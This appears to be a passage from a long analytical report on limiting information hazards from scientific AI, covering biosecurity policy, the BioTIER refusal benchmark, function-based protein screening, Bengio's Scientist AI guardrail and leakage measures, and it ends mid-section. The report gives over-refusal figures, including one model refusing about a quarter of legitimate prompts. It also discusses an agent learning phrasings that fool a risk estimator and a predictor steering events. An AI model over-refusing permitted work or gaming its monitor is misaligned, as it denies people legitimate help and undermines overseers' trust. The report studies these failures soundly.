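Much of this system is also new. Agencies had until November 17, 2026 to send guidance to institutions, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review boards. An earlier suspension of federal funding for potentially dangerous research stays in effect until the guidance and review procedures are in place.

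The important provision for scientific AI systems exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, from the prohibition unless a listed foreign country, institution or person takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make what the computer designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government chose to have an interagency group monitor AI in biology rather than bar funding for it. The policy also tells institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security and suggests that journal editors consider stricter review, but these instructions are too broad for any program to apply to a draft.

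An outcome rule does have one advantage over a check on finished documents, which is that it can apply before the work begins. If a laboratory abandons an experiment at the planning stage, it produces no dangerous results to withhold. Ekins and his colleagues did something similar when they chose not to narrow down their list of toxic molecules.

### Naming topics: BioTIER

The questions people ask chatbots and research assistants rarely contain a DNA sequence or a research proposal. BioTIER, from the nonprofit SecureBio, sorts topics into three tiers and measures whether language models follow them. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. The team then looked for gaps in coverage and wrote more prompts to fill them. The prompts vary in tone, length and directness so that a model cannot do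 well just by reacting to alarming words.

| Tier | Prompts | Kind of content | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of topics with the highest potential for mass harm | Nobody, apart from specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Detailed laboratory knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists under institutional oversight |
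| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and general or widely known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

The middle tier is the main difference from a simple ban. It lets a verified virologist get an answer that the general public cannot. Marshall and colleagues also recommend that developers remove top-tier content from training data, though such removal has limits. According to Chan and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training.

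Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026, running each prompt ten times on each model. For an ordinary user, a model should refuse the 398 prompts in the two restricted tiers and answer the 144 in the open tier. A jury of three smaller models classified each response by whether it contained the substance of the request, and all three classifications matched about 96% of the time.

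Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the restricted prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, while the highest rate among open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, was 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the open prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, the lowest rate. It answered about 14 of the 398 prompts it should have refused and refused about 34 of the 144 it should have answered. Most of the needless refusals were of harmless questions close to the boundary, such as general facts about dangerous subjects, so a researcher in an unrelated field of biology would meet fewer of them.

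The same test also showed how quickly such behavior can change. Marshall and colleagues ran four leading models again on July 2, only weeks after the first run:

| Model | Restricted prompts refused, May | Restricted prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

All four models answered the open prompts almost as often as before, within about two percentage points. Gemini's users therefore lost very little from its improvement, which is good evidence that gains in refusals don't always reduce useful answers. The drops for Grok and GPT-5.5 are a reason for outside testing, since users could not easily have noticed them.

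These figures are refusal rates, which do not directly measure safety. A response counted as an answer if it supplied the information requested, whether or not it was correct. Marshall and colleagues present the results as an upper limit on access to information and make no claim about uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm. They did not try to trick the models and did not test long conversations or languages other than English.

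### A new discovery is on no list

A list records known dangers, but scientific AI systems are meant to find things that nobody knows yet. The compound in the barnacle report was not on any list when the system found it. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomed the July 2026 policy's provision for case-by-case oversight, arguing that no number of lists can cover everything life sciences research will produce.

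Supporters can reply that known dangers are the ones an attacker can rely on. Novelty alone does not make a sequence dangerous, and Chan and colleagues note that no published study has yet taken an AI-designed human pathogen from design to experimental proof. Someone who wants to do harm this year would probably do better with an item that others have tested, and those are the items a list can include. The argument is sound for now, but it weakens as AI systems improve and more of them test their own designs.

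A better answer is to change what the rule lists. A rule that held back any report with toxicity figures beyond some level would have stopped the barnacle report, which contained such measurements, even though nobody had heard of the compound. It would also stop many reports that doctors and regulators need, so people would have to review the reports it held back. And it would work only for dangers that the system has measured or at least noticed.

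Faster updates would also help, but official lists change slowly. The July 2026 policy calls for a review at least every four years, and NTI wants Congress to require a review of the screening rules every two years. A laboratory could update its own list much faster by adding a compound on the day its system reports it, but that list would then hold the laboratory's most dangerous discoveries in one file.

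### Different form, same function

Similarity matching relies on things that act alike also looking alike. Evolution makes this roughly true of natural genes, but design programs have weakened the connection. Chan and colleagues describe two harmless cases. The model ProGen produced working lysozymes (enzymes that break down the walls of bacteria) that shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural proteins. Another model, ESM3, produced a glowing protein that shared only 58% with the closest one known. A program that looked for similarity to natural lysozymes or glowing proteins could easily have missed both.

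Dangerous proteins pose the same problem. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wittmann and others, who found that existing screening tools missed some proteins of concern that AI programs had redesigned. Wittmann's team then worked with four DNA synthesis companies on patches that improved detection.

The patches suggest the general reply, which is to screen by predicted function. A protein language model trained on many natural proteins converts a sequence into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Proteins with similar roles tend to lie near each other on this map even when their sequences differ. The screen then measures a sequence's distance on the map from known dangerous proteins and gives less weight to how many letters match.

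BioFirewall uses this method to check plans for editing the human genome. An AI agent submits a structured plan, and the program returns one of three verdicts: allow, flag for review or refuse. The verdict depends on the DNA to be inserted, the insertion site, the type of edit, the scale and whether children could inherit the change. A DNA supplier sees only the sequence, so it cannot judge the other factors. The insertion site alone can matter a great deal. Patients in some early gene therapy trials developed leukemia after the inserted DNA activated a nearby gene.

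The evidence for screening by function is encouraging but thin. Using safe stand-ins for toxins, Mahaboob Ali and colleagues found that a classifier caught 72% of them while wrongly flagging about 1.1% of harmless proteins. The 95% confidence interval around the 72% runs from 43% to 89%, so the true figure could be below half. The program the team released is different from this classifier and uses a smaller model and a simpler comparison. BioFirewall's scores for insertion sites were only a little better than chance. When comparing a gene where inserted DNA is known to cause cancer in mice with another gene, they ranked the cancer-causing one higher about 60% of the time.

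Suppose an AI system proposes 100,000 proteins, 10 of which are dangerous. Given its rates, the classifier would flag about 7 of the dangerous proteins and roughly 1,100 harmless ones. This is valuable for choosing what a person should review, because it cuts the number of designs from 100,000 to about 1,100. It is much less attractive as an automatic ban, because more than 99% of the blocked designs would be harmless and about three dangerous ones would still get through.

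BioFirewall refused none of the 288 legitimate plans in a separate test. If each plan is an independent trial, the highest false-refusal rate p consistent with this result at 95% confidence is given by (1 − p)^288 = 0.05, or about 1%. But the 288 plans came from only three templates. If each template counts as a single trial, the equation becomes (1 − p)^3 = 0.05, and p is about 63%. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues report both limits. The higher one is the safer guide for a researcher whose work resembles none of the three templates, and it excludes only false-refusal rates above about 63%.

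### The list is itself a hazard

A complete list of dangerous sequences, molecules or procedures would be among the most useful documents an attacker could find. Such a list is a data hazard if the entries contain details, and an attention hazard even if they contain only names.

Marshall and colleagues give the BioTIER prompts only to organizations with a legitimate reason to evaluate models. They found that a single theme in the top tier accounted for 42% to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four best models answered instead of refusing. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. They call the theme "CA-1" in their paper and do not reveal its subject, so developers have to ask SecureBio what to fix.

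Sentinel Bio applies the same caution to the screening system as a whole. One of Monrad and colleagues' aims for 2030 is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that policies and disclosures leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Yet Sentinel Bio also helped to fund BioTIER, whose public tracker shows how often each model refuses. The two choices can be reconciled because anyone can easily find out what a chatbot will answer, so a public ranking reveals little while putting pressure on developers. Probing a DNA supplier is riskier, since a flagged order can reach the FBI, so uncertainty about suppliers is more useful.

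BioFirewall keeps the dangerous material out of its list. The released program contains no sequences. To check inserted proteins, it stores averages of the vectors for 15 toxin stand-ins and 16 harmless proteins, each a row of 320 numbers. Nobody can read a recipe off such an average, because it blends several proteins. An automatic check confirms that the published files contain only vectors, scores and gene symbols.

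Forbidding listed content addresses the data hazard better than the other hazards. Anyone who has the screening program can still use it to find what resembles a toxin. The 2022 list of toxic molecules came from software that its developers had trained to recognize toxicity in order to avoid it. With 31 reference proteins, the released version of the screening program would be a crude guide. A more accurate screen would offer better protection, but it would also be more useful to someone looking for toxins to misuse.

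The other option is to keep the list secret, but that weakens the case for having one at all. Listed content was attractive because anyone could test the rule. If only a few officials may see the entries, a scientist whose paper the program blocks cannot check whether the entry was reasonable. An official tester can examine the program in confidence and publish the result without the entries. This is much better than nothing, but outsiders have to trust the tester. Rules that name outcomes largely avoid this problem because they are so general. Wain-Hobson points out that most of the seven outcomes in the American policy appeared in a public report in 2004.

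### The six modes under such a rule

Suppose the operator in the tank example has listed the compound and the coating. The program then blocks the exposure table, so the rule covers the data hazard, as it was designed to.

The one-sentence claim mentions the coating but not the compound, so a program that searches for the pair misses it. A rule against listed outcomes, such as finding a cheap way to weaken a storage tank, would catch this idea hazard but also the warning that tank owners need. Topic tiers can also catch some ideas. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refused both conceptual questions and harmless ones more often than other developers' models did.

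The workflow is a template hazard that does not mention the compound or the coating, so a list of items does not cover it. A tier for dual-use methods might cover it, if somebody recognized the workflow as a dual-use method.

The review of old weaknesses names the pair, so the program would flag it. But the weakness is already public, and BioTIER deliberately puts widely known information in its open tier. The review is an attention hazard because of the order in which it ranks the weaknesses, and a rule that named items, outcomes or topics would not cover that order.

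The vivid account of the collapse passes every check because an evocation hazard can arise without any forbidden fact. For signaling hazards, the rule itself causes harm. The system that discussed every other coating but declined questions about this one was following a list, and the more faithfully a system follows its list, the more clearly its refusals reveal what is on it.

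## The case for withholding answers that raise the predicted chance of harm

A rule against listed content applies to a document in the same way regardless of who reads it or what happens next. Since 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several groups of co-authors have worked on a rule based on consequences instead. Before the system releases an answer, a program estimates how likely a particular harm is if the system releases it and if the system withholds it. If release raises the estimate too much, the system withholds the answer.

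In the tank example, nobody would need to put the compound on a list, but the program would have to infer that an exposure table could help someone damage a tank, which is much harder than looking up a name. The two papers that set out the mathematics support it with proofs, informal arguments and one small simulation.

### The most pessimistic plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) started from the problem that the true probability that an action will cause harm is unknown, because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. They imagined a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. That member may be outvoted, but if the committee instead adopts the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, the true probability cannot be higher.

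Some theories are more plausible than others, so the method weights each one by its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data. The posterior is proportional to the theory's prior probability multiplied by the probability the theory assigned to the data. When the observations are independent and come from a fixed source, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm under that theory and picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the chance of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true chance of harm, though the proof does not establish how much data is enough.

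A system that acts on the world also changes the data it receives, so the paper gives a second method for such systems. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a chosen share of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. If the chosen share is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true chance of harm.

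Suppose a laboratory has three theories about what will happen if it publishes a report. The first has a posterior of 70% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, the second has a posterior of 25% and predicts 1%, and the third has a posterior of 5% and predicts 40%. The weighted average is about 2.3%. With a chosen share of 2%, the guardrail keeps all three theories and uses the highest estimate, 40%. With a share of 10%, it drops the third theory and uses 1%, which is less cautious than the weighted average. The result therefore depends heavily on the share, and the guarantee requires a very low one. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million and the laboratory wanted 95% confidence, the share would have to be below 5 in 100 million, and the guardrail would keep almost any theory that the data had not ruled out.

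The simulation showed the same difficulty. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options and earned a reward each time, but the game "exploded" and ended if a reward exceeded a limit. The agent did not know which of 1,024 possible reward rules applied. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a low share rejected almost every action, so the game rarely exploded but the agent earned little. With a high share, it rejected very few actions and the game often exploded. At intermediate shares, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average. Each reward rule had a prior of 1/1,024, so the guarantee was vacuous for any share above about one in a thousand. The test was also easy because the true rule was always among the 1,024. A laboratory guessing what strangers will do with a report cannot be sure that the theories it considers include the true one.

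The method also needs data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues left collecting it to future work. They did consider that records of harm might be unreliable. A theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when somebody records harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so a cautious guardrail should keep both. Records of harm from information hazards are poor, and in the barnacle case the laboratory might never have heard of the misuse.

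### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio and co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the design, which centers on a predictor that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. The predictor could answer scientific questions directly or serve as a guardrail that checks the outputs of a less trusted AI system.

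A guardrail is useful only if its estimates of danger can be trusted, and two features of the design are meant to ensure this. First, the training data keep facts separate from claims. If a manufacturer's leaflet states that a coating withstands every household product, the data record only that the manufacturer said so. Whether the coating does withstand them is a separate variable, whose probability the predictor has to estimate from all the evidence. Second, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives its answers, which is why the title calls it "disinterested". The guardrail does weigh consequences, but in a separate program whose criteria an auditor can inspect.

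In the 2026 version, the guardrail uses the predictor's overall estimate instead of the most pessimistic theory, with a threshold low enough to allow for error. In the example with three theories, it would start from 2.3% instead of 40%. This should make it much less overcautious, but it brings back the problem of the committee vote, in which a correct minority can be outvoted.

Much of the design has not yet been implemented. For instance, Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for separating facts from claims but do not provide a finished algorithm.

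### The rule for a single answer

The 2026 rule measures risk in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The designers first describe a harmful event, H. For each answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer (p₁) and if it abstains on that question (p₀). It then computes

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

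and withholds the answer if the result is at least a threshold, α. These are some results with α set at 0.5:

| Chance of harm if the system abstains | Chance if it answers | Rise in log-odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.41 | Release |
| 40% | 50% | 0.41 | Release |

Doubling a small probability adds about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, on this scale, however small the probability is. That makes the scale suitable for rare catastrophes, where a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% matters but looks negligible in percentage points. But the answer in the last row passes even though it adds ten percentage points of risk, a hundred times as much as the answer in the first row. Designers who expect a high background risk would therefore need an absolute limit as well.

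Log-odds become infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the paper sets a floor and a ceiling on the estimates. With a floor of 0.1%, an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to one in two thousand counts as no increase, although the risk has grown 500-fold. With a much lower floor, the system would withhold answers over risks that hardly anyone would worry about.

In the formal results, an "answer" is a single number, such as a 97% probability that a certain compound weakens a certain coating. Such a number can be a data hazard, but scientific AI systems also release tables, code and whole papers. Although the design allows a guardrail to check these outputs, the proofs cover only single-number answers.

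### Fifty acceptable answers

Suppose α is 0.1 and a system gives fifty answers, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05. Every answer passes. If each rise starts from the level the previous answers left, the rises add up to 2.5, which multiplies the odds by e^2.5, or about 12. A risk of 0.1% would become about 1.2%. This could happen if somebody asked about household compounds one at a time, since each "no" would leave fewer compounds to try.

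A record of past questions helps with part of the problem. If two answers are harmless on their own but dangerous together, a guardrail that has the first in its context should predict that the second would greatly raise the chance of harm. The record does not stop a series of answers that each raise the chance only slightly.

Bengio and colleagues respond with a second threshold, A_safe, for the whole course of deployment. They compare the chance of H under the guarded system, over everything it releases, with the chance under a system that never answers. If A_safe were 0.5, the fifty answers would exceed it by a factor of five. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this limit does not follow from the rule for single answers, so designers have to check separately that it holds or assume that it does.

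If the number of answers has a known maximum, and the designers can show how individual rises add up, they can divide the total limit among the answers. A limit of 0.5 allows 0.01 for each of fifty answers but only 0.00005 for each of 10,000, which would probably block a lot of ordinary science. A running budget seems more practical because harmless answers would use none of it, but a series of trivial risks could use it up just before the system found something worth a larger risk. The paper leaves running budgets to future work, along with deployments in which several predictors interact. The second gap matters because the harm does not depend on which laboratory supplied the information. If ten laboratories each used up a budget of 0.5 on the same harm and the effects added, the odds would rise about 148-fold.

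The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training will produce a predictor that breaks the overall limit. The bound is the product of two quantities, the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors with about the same training loss, and the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can compute either quantity directly, so the result depends on an argument that the share is tiny.

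According to that argument, serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The barnacle report required only one mistake, so the same arithmetic gives 1%. Bengio and colleagues restrict the argument to harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. It therefore fits gradual manipulation, or knowledge that accumulates over many answers, better than a data hazard, where one table may be enough to cause harm.

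### Readers and the six modes

Suppose H is the event that somebody deliberately damages a storage tank. The verdict depends on the predicted chance of H and not on how H would come about, so the rule could in principle cover all six versions of the tank finding. The exposure table raises the chance of H, and the one-sentence claim raises it less. The review of old weaknesses contains no new facts, but it still raises the estimate if its ranking makes an attack more likely. The vivid account may raise the estimate by changing what some reader wants to do, while the dry notice does not, so two texts with the same facts can get different verdicts.

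The wording of H matters for the workflow. Because the workflow finds weaknesses in any coating, it mostly endangers structures other than storage tanks, and an H that mentions only tanks would leave out most of the harm.

Refusals are harder to handle because they can also reveal information. If people can infer from a system's silence about one coating that the coating is weak, then abstaining already raises the chance of harm. Releasing the answer adds less to that chance, so the rule for single answers permits release more readily. The limit on the whole deployment handles this better because its baseline is a system that never answers anything, and silence about every coating does not single one out. How much attackers learn from silence is an empirical question.

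For this to work, the world model must include readers. If it contained only the laboratory, no report could change the predicted chance that a stranger damages a tank. The two estimates would be equal, and the system would release all six versions.

The set of possible human actions that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed either includes the actions of a capable person who means harm or excludes them. With probabilities, such a person can be treated as possible but unlikely. Suppose 10,000 people will read a report, and one person in a million both wants to damage a tank and has the means to try. The chance that at least one such person is among the readers is about 1%. If that person would succeed 1% of the time without the report and 10% of the time with it, the report raises the chance of sabotage from about 0.01% to about 0.1%, an increase of about 2.3 in log-odds.

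The rise of 2.3 in the log-odds hardly depends on the guess about how common such readers are. If they were ten times as common, both probabilities would be about ten times as high and the rise would be almost the same. The predictor does have to estimate the uplift accurately, meaning how much more often a saboteur would succeed with the report. This is an advantage of the log-odds scale, since uplift is easier to study than the intentions of unknown readers. The advantage disappears when H has other common causes. If H also included accidental damage, which has a 3% chance, the same report would raise the log-odds by only about 0.03, which is below most thresholds.

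### Misuse, missed hazards and costly silence

The theorem does not cover deliberate human misuse. Bengio and colleagues address harm from hidden goals in the predictor itself, and exclude both hostile queries and people who intentionally use an honest predictor to do harm. They do hope that the guardrail will prevent some misuse, and give this as a reason not to release the predictor's answers unfiltered. The guardrail might well stop a saboteur's question, but the theorem does not show how often. This is a large gap for information hazards, because in the most serious cases an honest system gives true information to somebody who misuses it.

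The guarantee also depends on the predictor's data. Bengio and colleagues measure safety against the Bayesian posterior, the best estimate that anyone could draw from those data and the prior. If neither suggests that a compound is dangerous, the posterior chance of harm is low, and a predictor that releases the report counts as safe. They treat whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards as a separate question, which their theorems do not settle.

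On this point the rule still compares well with a list. In the barnacle case, the laboratory could include the new toxicity measurements in the context it gives the guardrail. The rule would do worse with a finding that becomes dangerous only when a reader combines it with information that is in neither the data nor the context.

Finally, the comparison with abstention assumes that silence is safe, and the paper says that cases where abstention carries risk need separate analysis. The tank finding is such a case. Suppose publication would lower the chance of an accidental failure from 3% to 1%, because cleaning crews would stop using the compound, and raise the chance of sabotage from 0.1% to 0.5%. If H is sabotage, the log-odds rise by 1.6 and the system withholds a warning that owners need. If H is any tank failure, accidental or deliberate, its chance falls from about 3.1% to about 1.5%,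 so the system publishes. Unlike a rule against listed content, this approach lets designers weigh these risks against each other, but they have to decide whether an accident and an attack count equally.

In the appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues suggested a definition of harm that also supports withholding answers. Under this definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. If the default is today's accident rate, a system that says nothing about the compound causes no harm because its silence leaves the rate no higher, even if a warning would have prevented many accidents.

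### Influence through honest answers

A system that only answers questions can still change the world through its readers, as with the theorem prover's library of proofs. The problem is more acute for forecasts, because publishing a forecast can make it come true. Suppose a laboratory's system predicts the chance that most tank owners will replace their coatings this year. If the published forecast is 90%, contractors hire staff, owners hurry to book them, and most coatings do get replaced. If it is 10%, few owners replace theirs. Either forecast may turn out to be accurate, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one to publish, and whoever chooses affects what happens.

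Bengio and colleagues require that a forecast still be the predictor's own estimate after accounting for the effect of publishing it. When several forecasts meet this condition, the program around the predictor chooses among them by explicit criteria, such as a lower predicted chance of harm. The chosen forecast still influences what happens, but people can audit how it was chosen.

A more serious worry is that a predictor might learn to steer events deliberately, because a more predictable world would mean fewer errors. The design removes this incentive by training the predictor on a fixed dataset, so its answers cannot change the data that determine its score, and by barring developers from choosing between versions based on how well each performed after release. In one of the paper's examples, published forecasts can nudge a number that drifts left and right at random. A predictor that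 satisfies the paper's symmetry condition cannot drive the number from every starting point to a chosen target on one side. As acknowledged in the paper, it could still drive the number to the midpoint, so the protection is incomplete even in this simple setting.

The protection also covers only the predictor, but in many research systems an ordinary language model would write the reports and the guardrail would filter them. If developers train that model on results, it may learn which phrasings get a low risk estimate, whether or not the content is safe. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues listed this as an open problem, asking how to ensure that the agent has not found loopholes in the risk estimator.

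### Can anyone specify harm completely?

Someone has to describe H, and one line of argument holds that no description can be complete. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) claimed that complete specification is impossible for any system in which harm is defined outside the specification. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) restated the claim for cases where harm is ambiguous or depends on context. The argument uses entropy, which measures how uncertain something is, and mutual information, which measures how much of that uncertainty a second thing removes. Young's theorem is that the mutual information between a specification and actual harm is always less than the entropy of harm, so some uncertainty remains whatever the algorithm or the amount of data.

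Young derives this from the premise that harm is external to the specification and the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about their source. But the inequality shows only that a specification removes at most all of the uncertainty about harm. Concluding that it removes less than all requires assuming that the specification leaves some doubt about what is harmful, which is the conclusion itself. Being external and uncertain is not enough. Whether a tank will burst today is an uncertain fact about the outside world, yet a perfect sensor would remove all the uncertainty. Harm in general is different because people disagree about it and no sensor can settle the matter. That observation makes Young's claim plausible, and the theorem adds little support.

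*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even if every specification is incomplete, some may still be safe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. An incomplete specification can err toward caution. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports are dangerous. A cautious rule withholds 100 reports, including all 10 dangerous ones, and a lax rule withholds only 5 reports, all of them dangerous. The cautious rule removes about 42% of the uncertainty about which reports are dangerous, and the lax rule about 44%. Young proposes this percentage as a measure of how well a system is aligned. The lax rule scores slightly better on it, although it releases five dangerous reports and the cautious rule releases none.

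Gaps in a specification matter more when a capable system optimizes against it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under certain conditions, a lower bound on how much information a safe reward function must contain about the true one. The bound depends partly on how reliably a well-informed agent could bring about each possible outcome. Bengio and colleagues reply that H need not be perfect, because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it and the predictor is not trained to pursue or avoid it. They concede that a definition of harm able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Their reply is convincing for a predictor that answers questions, but weaker for a research agent that can redraft a report until the guardrail accepts it.

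*The Specification Trap* (2025) criticizes fixed, closed specifications but does not reject specification altogether. Scientist AI partly answers this objection because its designers can describe H in ordinary language and the predictor spreads its probability over several interpretations. If it is unclear whether "damage to a tank" includes slow corrosion, an output that speeds up corrosion still raises the estimate, in proportion to how likely that reading is. However, the description stays fixed until somebody revises it.

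Another objection comes from computability. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide at run time whether an action will cause harm. This rules out a guardrail that is never wrong and never unsure. A guardrail can still estimate probabilities and abstain when in doubt, since a system can always avoid releasing something harmful by releasing less. People would then miss some useful answers, and the 2024 simulation suggests that this loss could be large.

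Young's own remedy is to supplement software with hardware that limits a machine's speed, force and reach regardless of what its program does, as a circuit breaker cuts the power when the current is too high. Such limits are sensible for robots, and he acknowledges that physical harms may be easier to specify than others, but physical limits did not stop the barnacle report.

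## The case for limiting what readers can infer

Someone who wants to damage a tank and needs to know which compound weakens its coating can learn this equally well from one report that names the compound or from forty that together make it obvious. Some computer scientists would therefore limit what a reader can work out from all of a system's outputs combined. Unlike the rule on predicted harm, this limit only requires guessing what the reader believes before and after seeing the outputs, not what the reader will do next.

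The idea comes from statistical privacy, the study of how an agency can publish figures about a population without exposing the people in it. Researchers first hoped to prevent all unwanted inferences, then proved that they could not and settled for a weaker guarantee.

### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not learn without it. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that, under some technical conditions, no useful database can meet this goal, because readers may have auxiliary information, meaning knowledge from other sources. According to *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), Dalenius's paper already allowed for such information, which it called "extra-objective data".

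In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is a secret. A reader hears that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, which reveals little to anyone who doesn't know that average. With a database of average heights by nationality, the reader can work out Gross's height, even if Gross is not in the database.

The general proof shows how to construct such cases. Suppose the secret is a single bit, 1, and one of the useful facts in the database is also a bit, 0. An informant who knows both tells the reader only that the two bits differ. The hint alone doesn't help the reader, because the secret could still be either 0 or 1. But a reader who looks up the useful bit and finds 0 can conclude that the secret is 1. Longer secrets work the same way as long as the database provides enough facts that the reader could not have predicted. Adding noise to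 the database's answers doesn't prevent this, because the informant can use a code that tolerates errors.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, conceded that this informant's reader is "arguably contrived", and did not want anyone to give up on limiting disclosure. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) uses a less contrived reader, who knows every record except one. If the database gives an exact total of everyone's income, that reader can find the missing income by subtraction.

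Dwork and Naor wrote that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". An encrypted message can stay secret because only the intended recipient has the key. A database has no such key, since the legitimate user and the adversary may be the same person. Scientific reports have this problem too, because the engineer who maintains a tank and the saboteur read the same text. Even a price list identifies a compound to a saboteur who has heard that it is the second-cheapest cleaner on the market.

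### Differential privacy

Dwork and her collaborators replaced Dalenius's goal with a promise that an agency can keep. Differential privacy compares two databases that differ in only one person's record. A randomized program K gives ε-differential privacy if, for any two such databases D₁ and D₂ and any set of outputs S,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

With ε at 0.1, one person's participation in a survey can make any given result at most about 10.5% more likely. The participation of a group of ten can make it at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. Dwork expected the protection to weaken for larger groups, because the purpose of a database is to reveal facts about large groups.

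The program can keep this promise by adding random noise. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) imagine a survey that counts 523 women aged 52 if Jessie takes part and 522 if she does not. One person can change a count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough. With ε at 0.1, the published figure would be off by about 10 on average, or about 2%, which would hide whether Jessie took part. The paper came largely from the US Census Bureau, which used differential privacy to protect the 2020 census figures for redrawing electoral districts.

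Differential privacy does not protect everything that a person might want to keep private. Kifer and colleagues give the example of an American study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972 and linked smoking to cancer. An insurer can now infer that a young chain smoker is at higher risk and charge him more, but the study did not violate his privacy because it never had his data. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) states the general principle that differential privacy's guarantees cover only information that the dataset directly includes. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), Bun, Desfontaines and eight colleagues, including Dwork and Naor, warned that counting such inferences as violations would "define science to be a privacy attack".

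Differential privacy is designed to hide individual records while preserving general facts. This works well for a census, but it makes the method nearly useless against dangerous findings. The fact that a compound weakens a coating is general, like the link between smoking and cancer. In the barnacle case, the laboratory could have added enough noise to hide any single test sample, and readers would still have learned that the compound was dangerous.

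A rule about findings therefore has to return to Dalenius's comparison between what a reader knows before and after a release. Kifer and colleagues object that under this comparison, anything a reader learns counts as a violation, even the fact that smoking causes cancer. The obvious way to avoid this objection is to specify in advance which conclusions readers should not be able to draw.

### Measuring leakage

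Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, took this approach with language models. They argued that judging each answer separately is not enough, because answers that look harmless can add up to a dangerous one. In their framework, the operator first lists the forbidden questions and specifies which answers to each one readers should not reach. If a reader's belief in a forbidden answer is b₀ before seeing the outputs and b₁ afterwards, the leakage is

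b₁ × ln(b₁/b₀)

| Belief before | Belief after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Belief rises ninefold in each of the first two rows, so a measure that used only the logarithm would give them the same score. But the first reader is now fairly sure of the answer, while the second still has almost no idea. Multiplying by the final belief gives the first case a higher score. In the tank example, a reader initially suspects 200 compounds equally. After seeing the exposure table, the reader's belief in the correct compound rises from 0.005 to 1, a leakage of about 5.3.

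Only forbidden answers count towards leakage, so Glukhov and colleagues accept a reader becoming confident in a permitted answer, even if it is wrong. If a misleading report lowers a reader's belief in the right answer from 0.1 to 0.01, the leakage is slightly negative. That may be tolerable for a chatbot under attack, but a laboratory that misled readers to improve its score would damage the norm of truthful reporting that Bostrom wanted to protect.

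### The limit and what it costs

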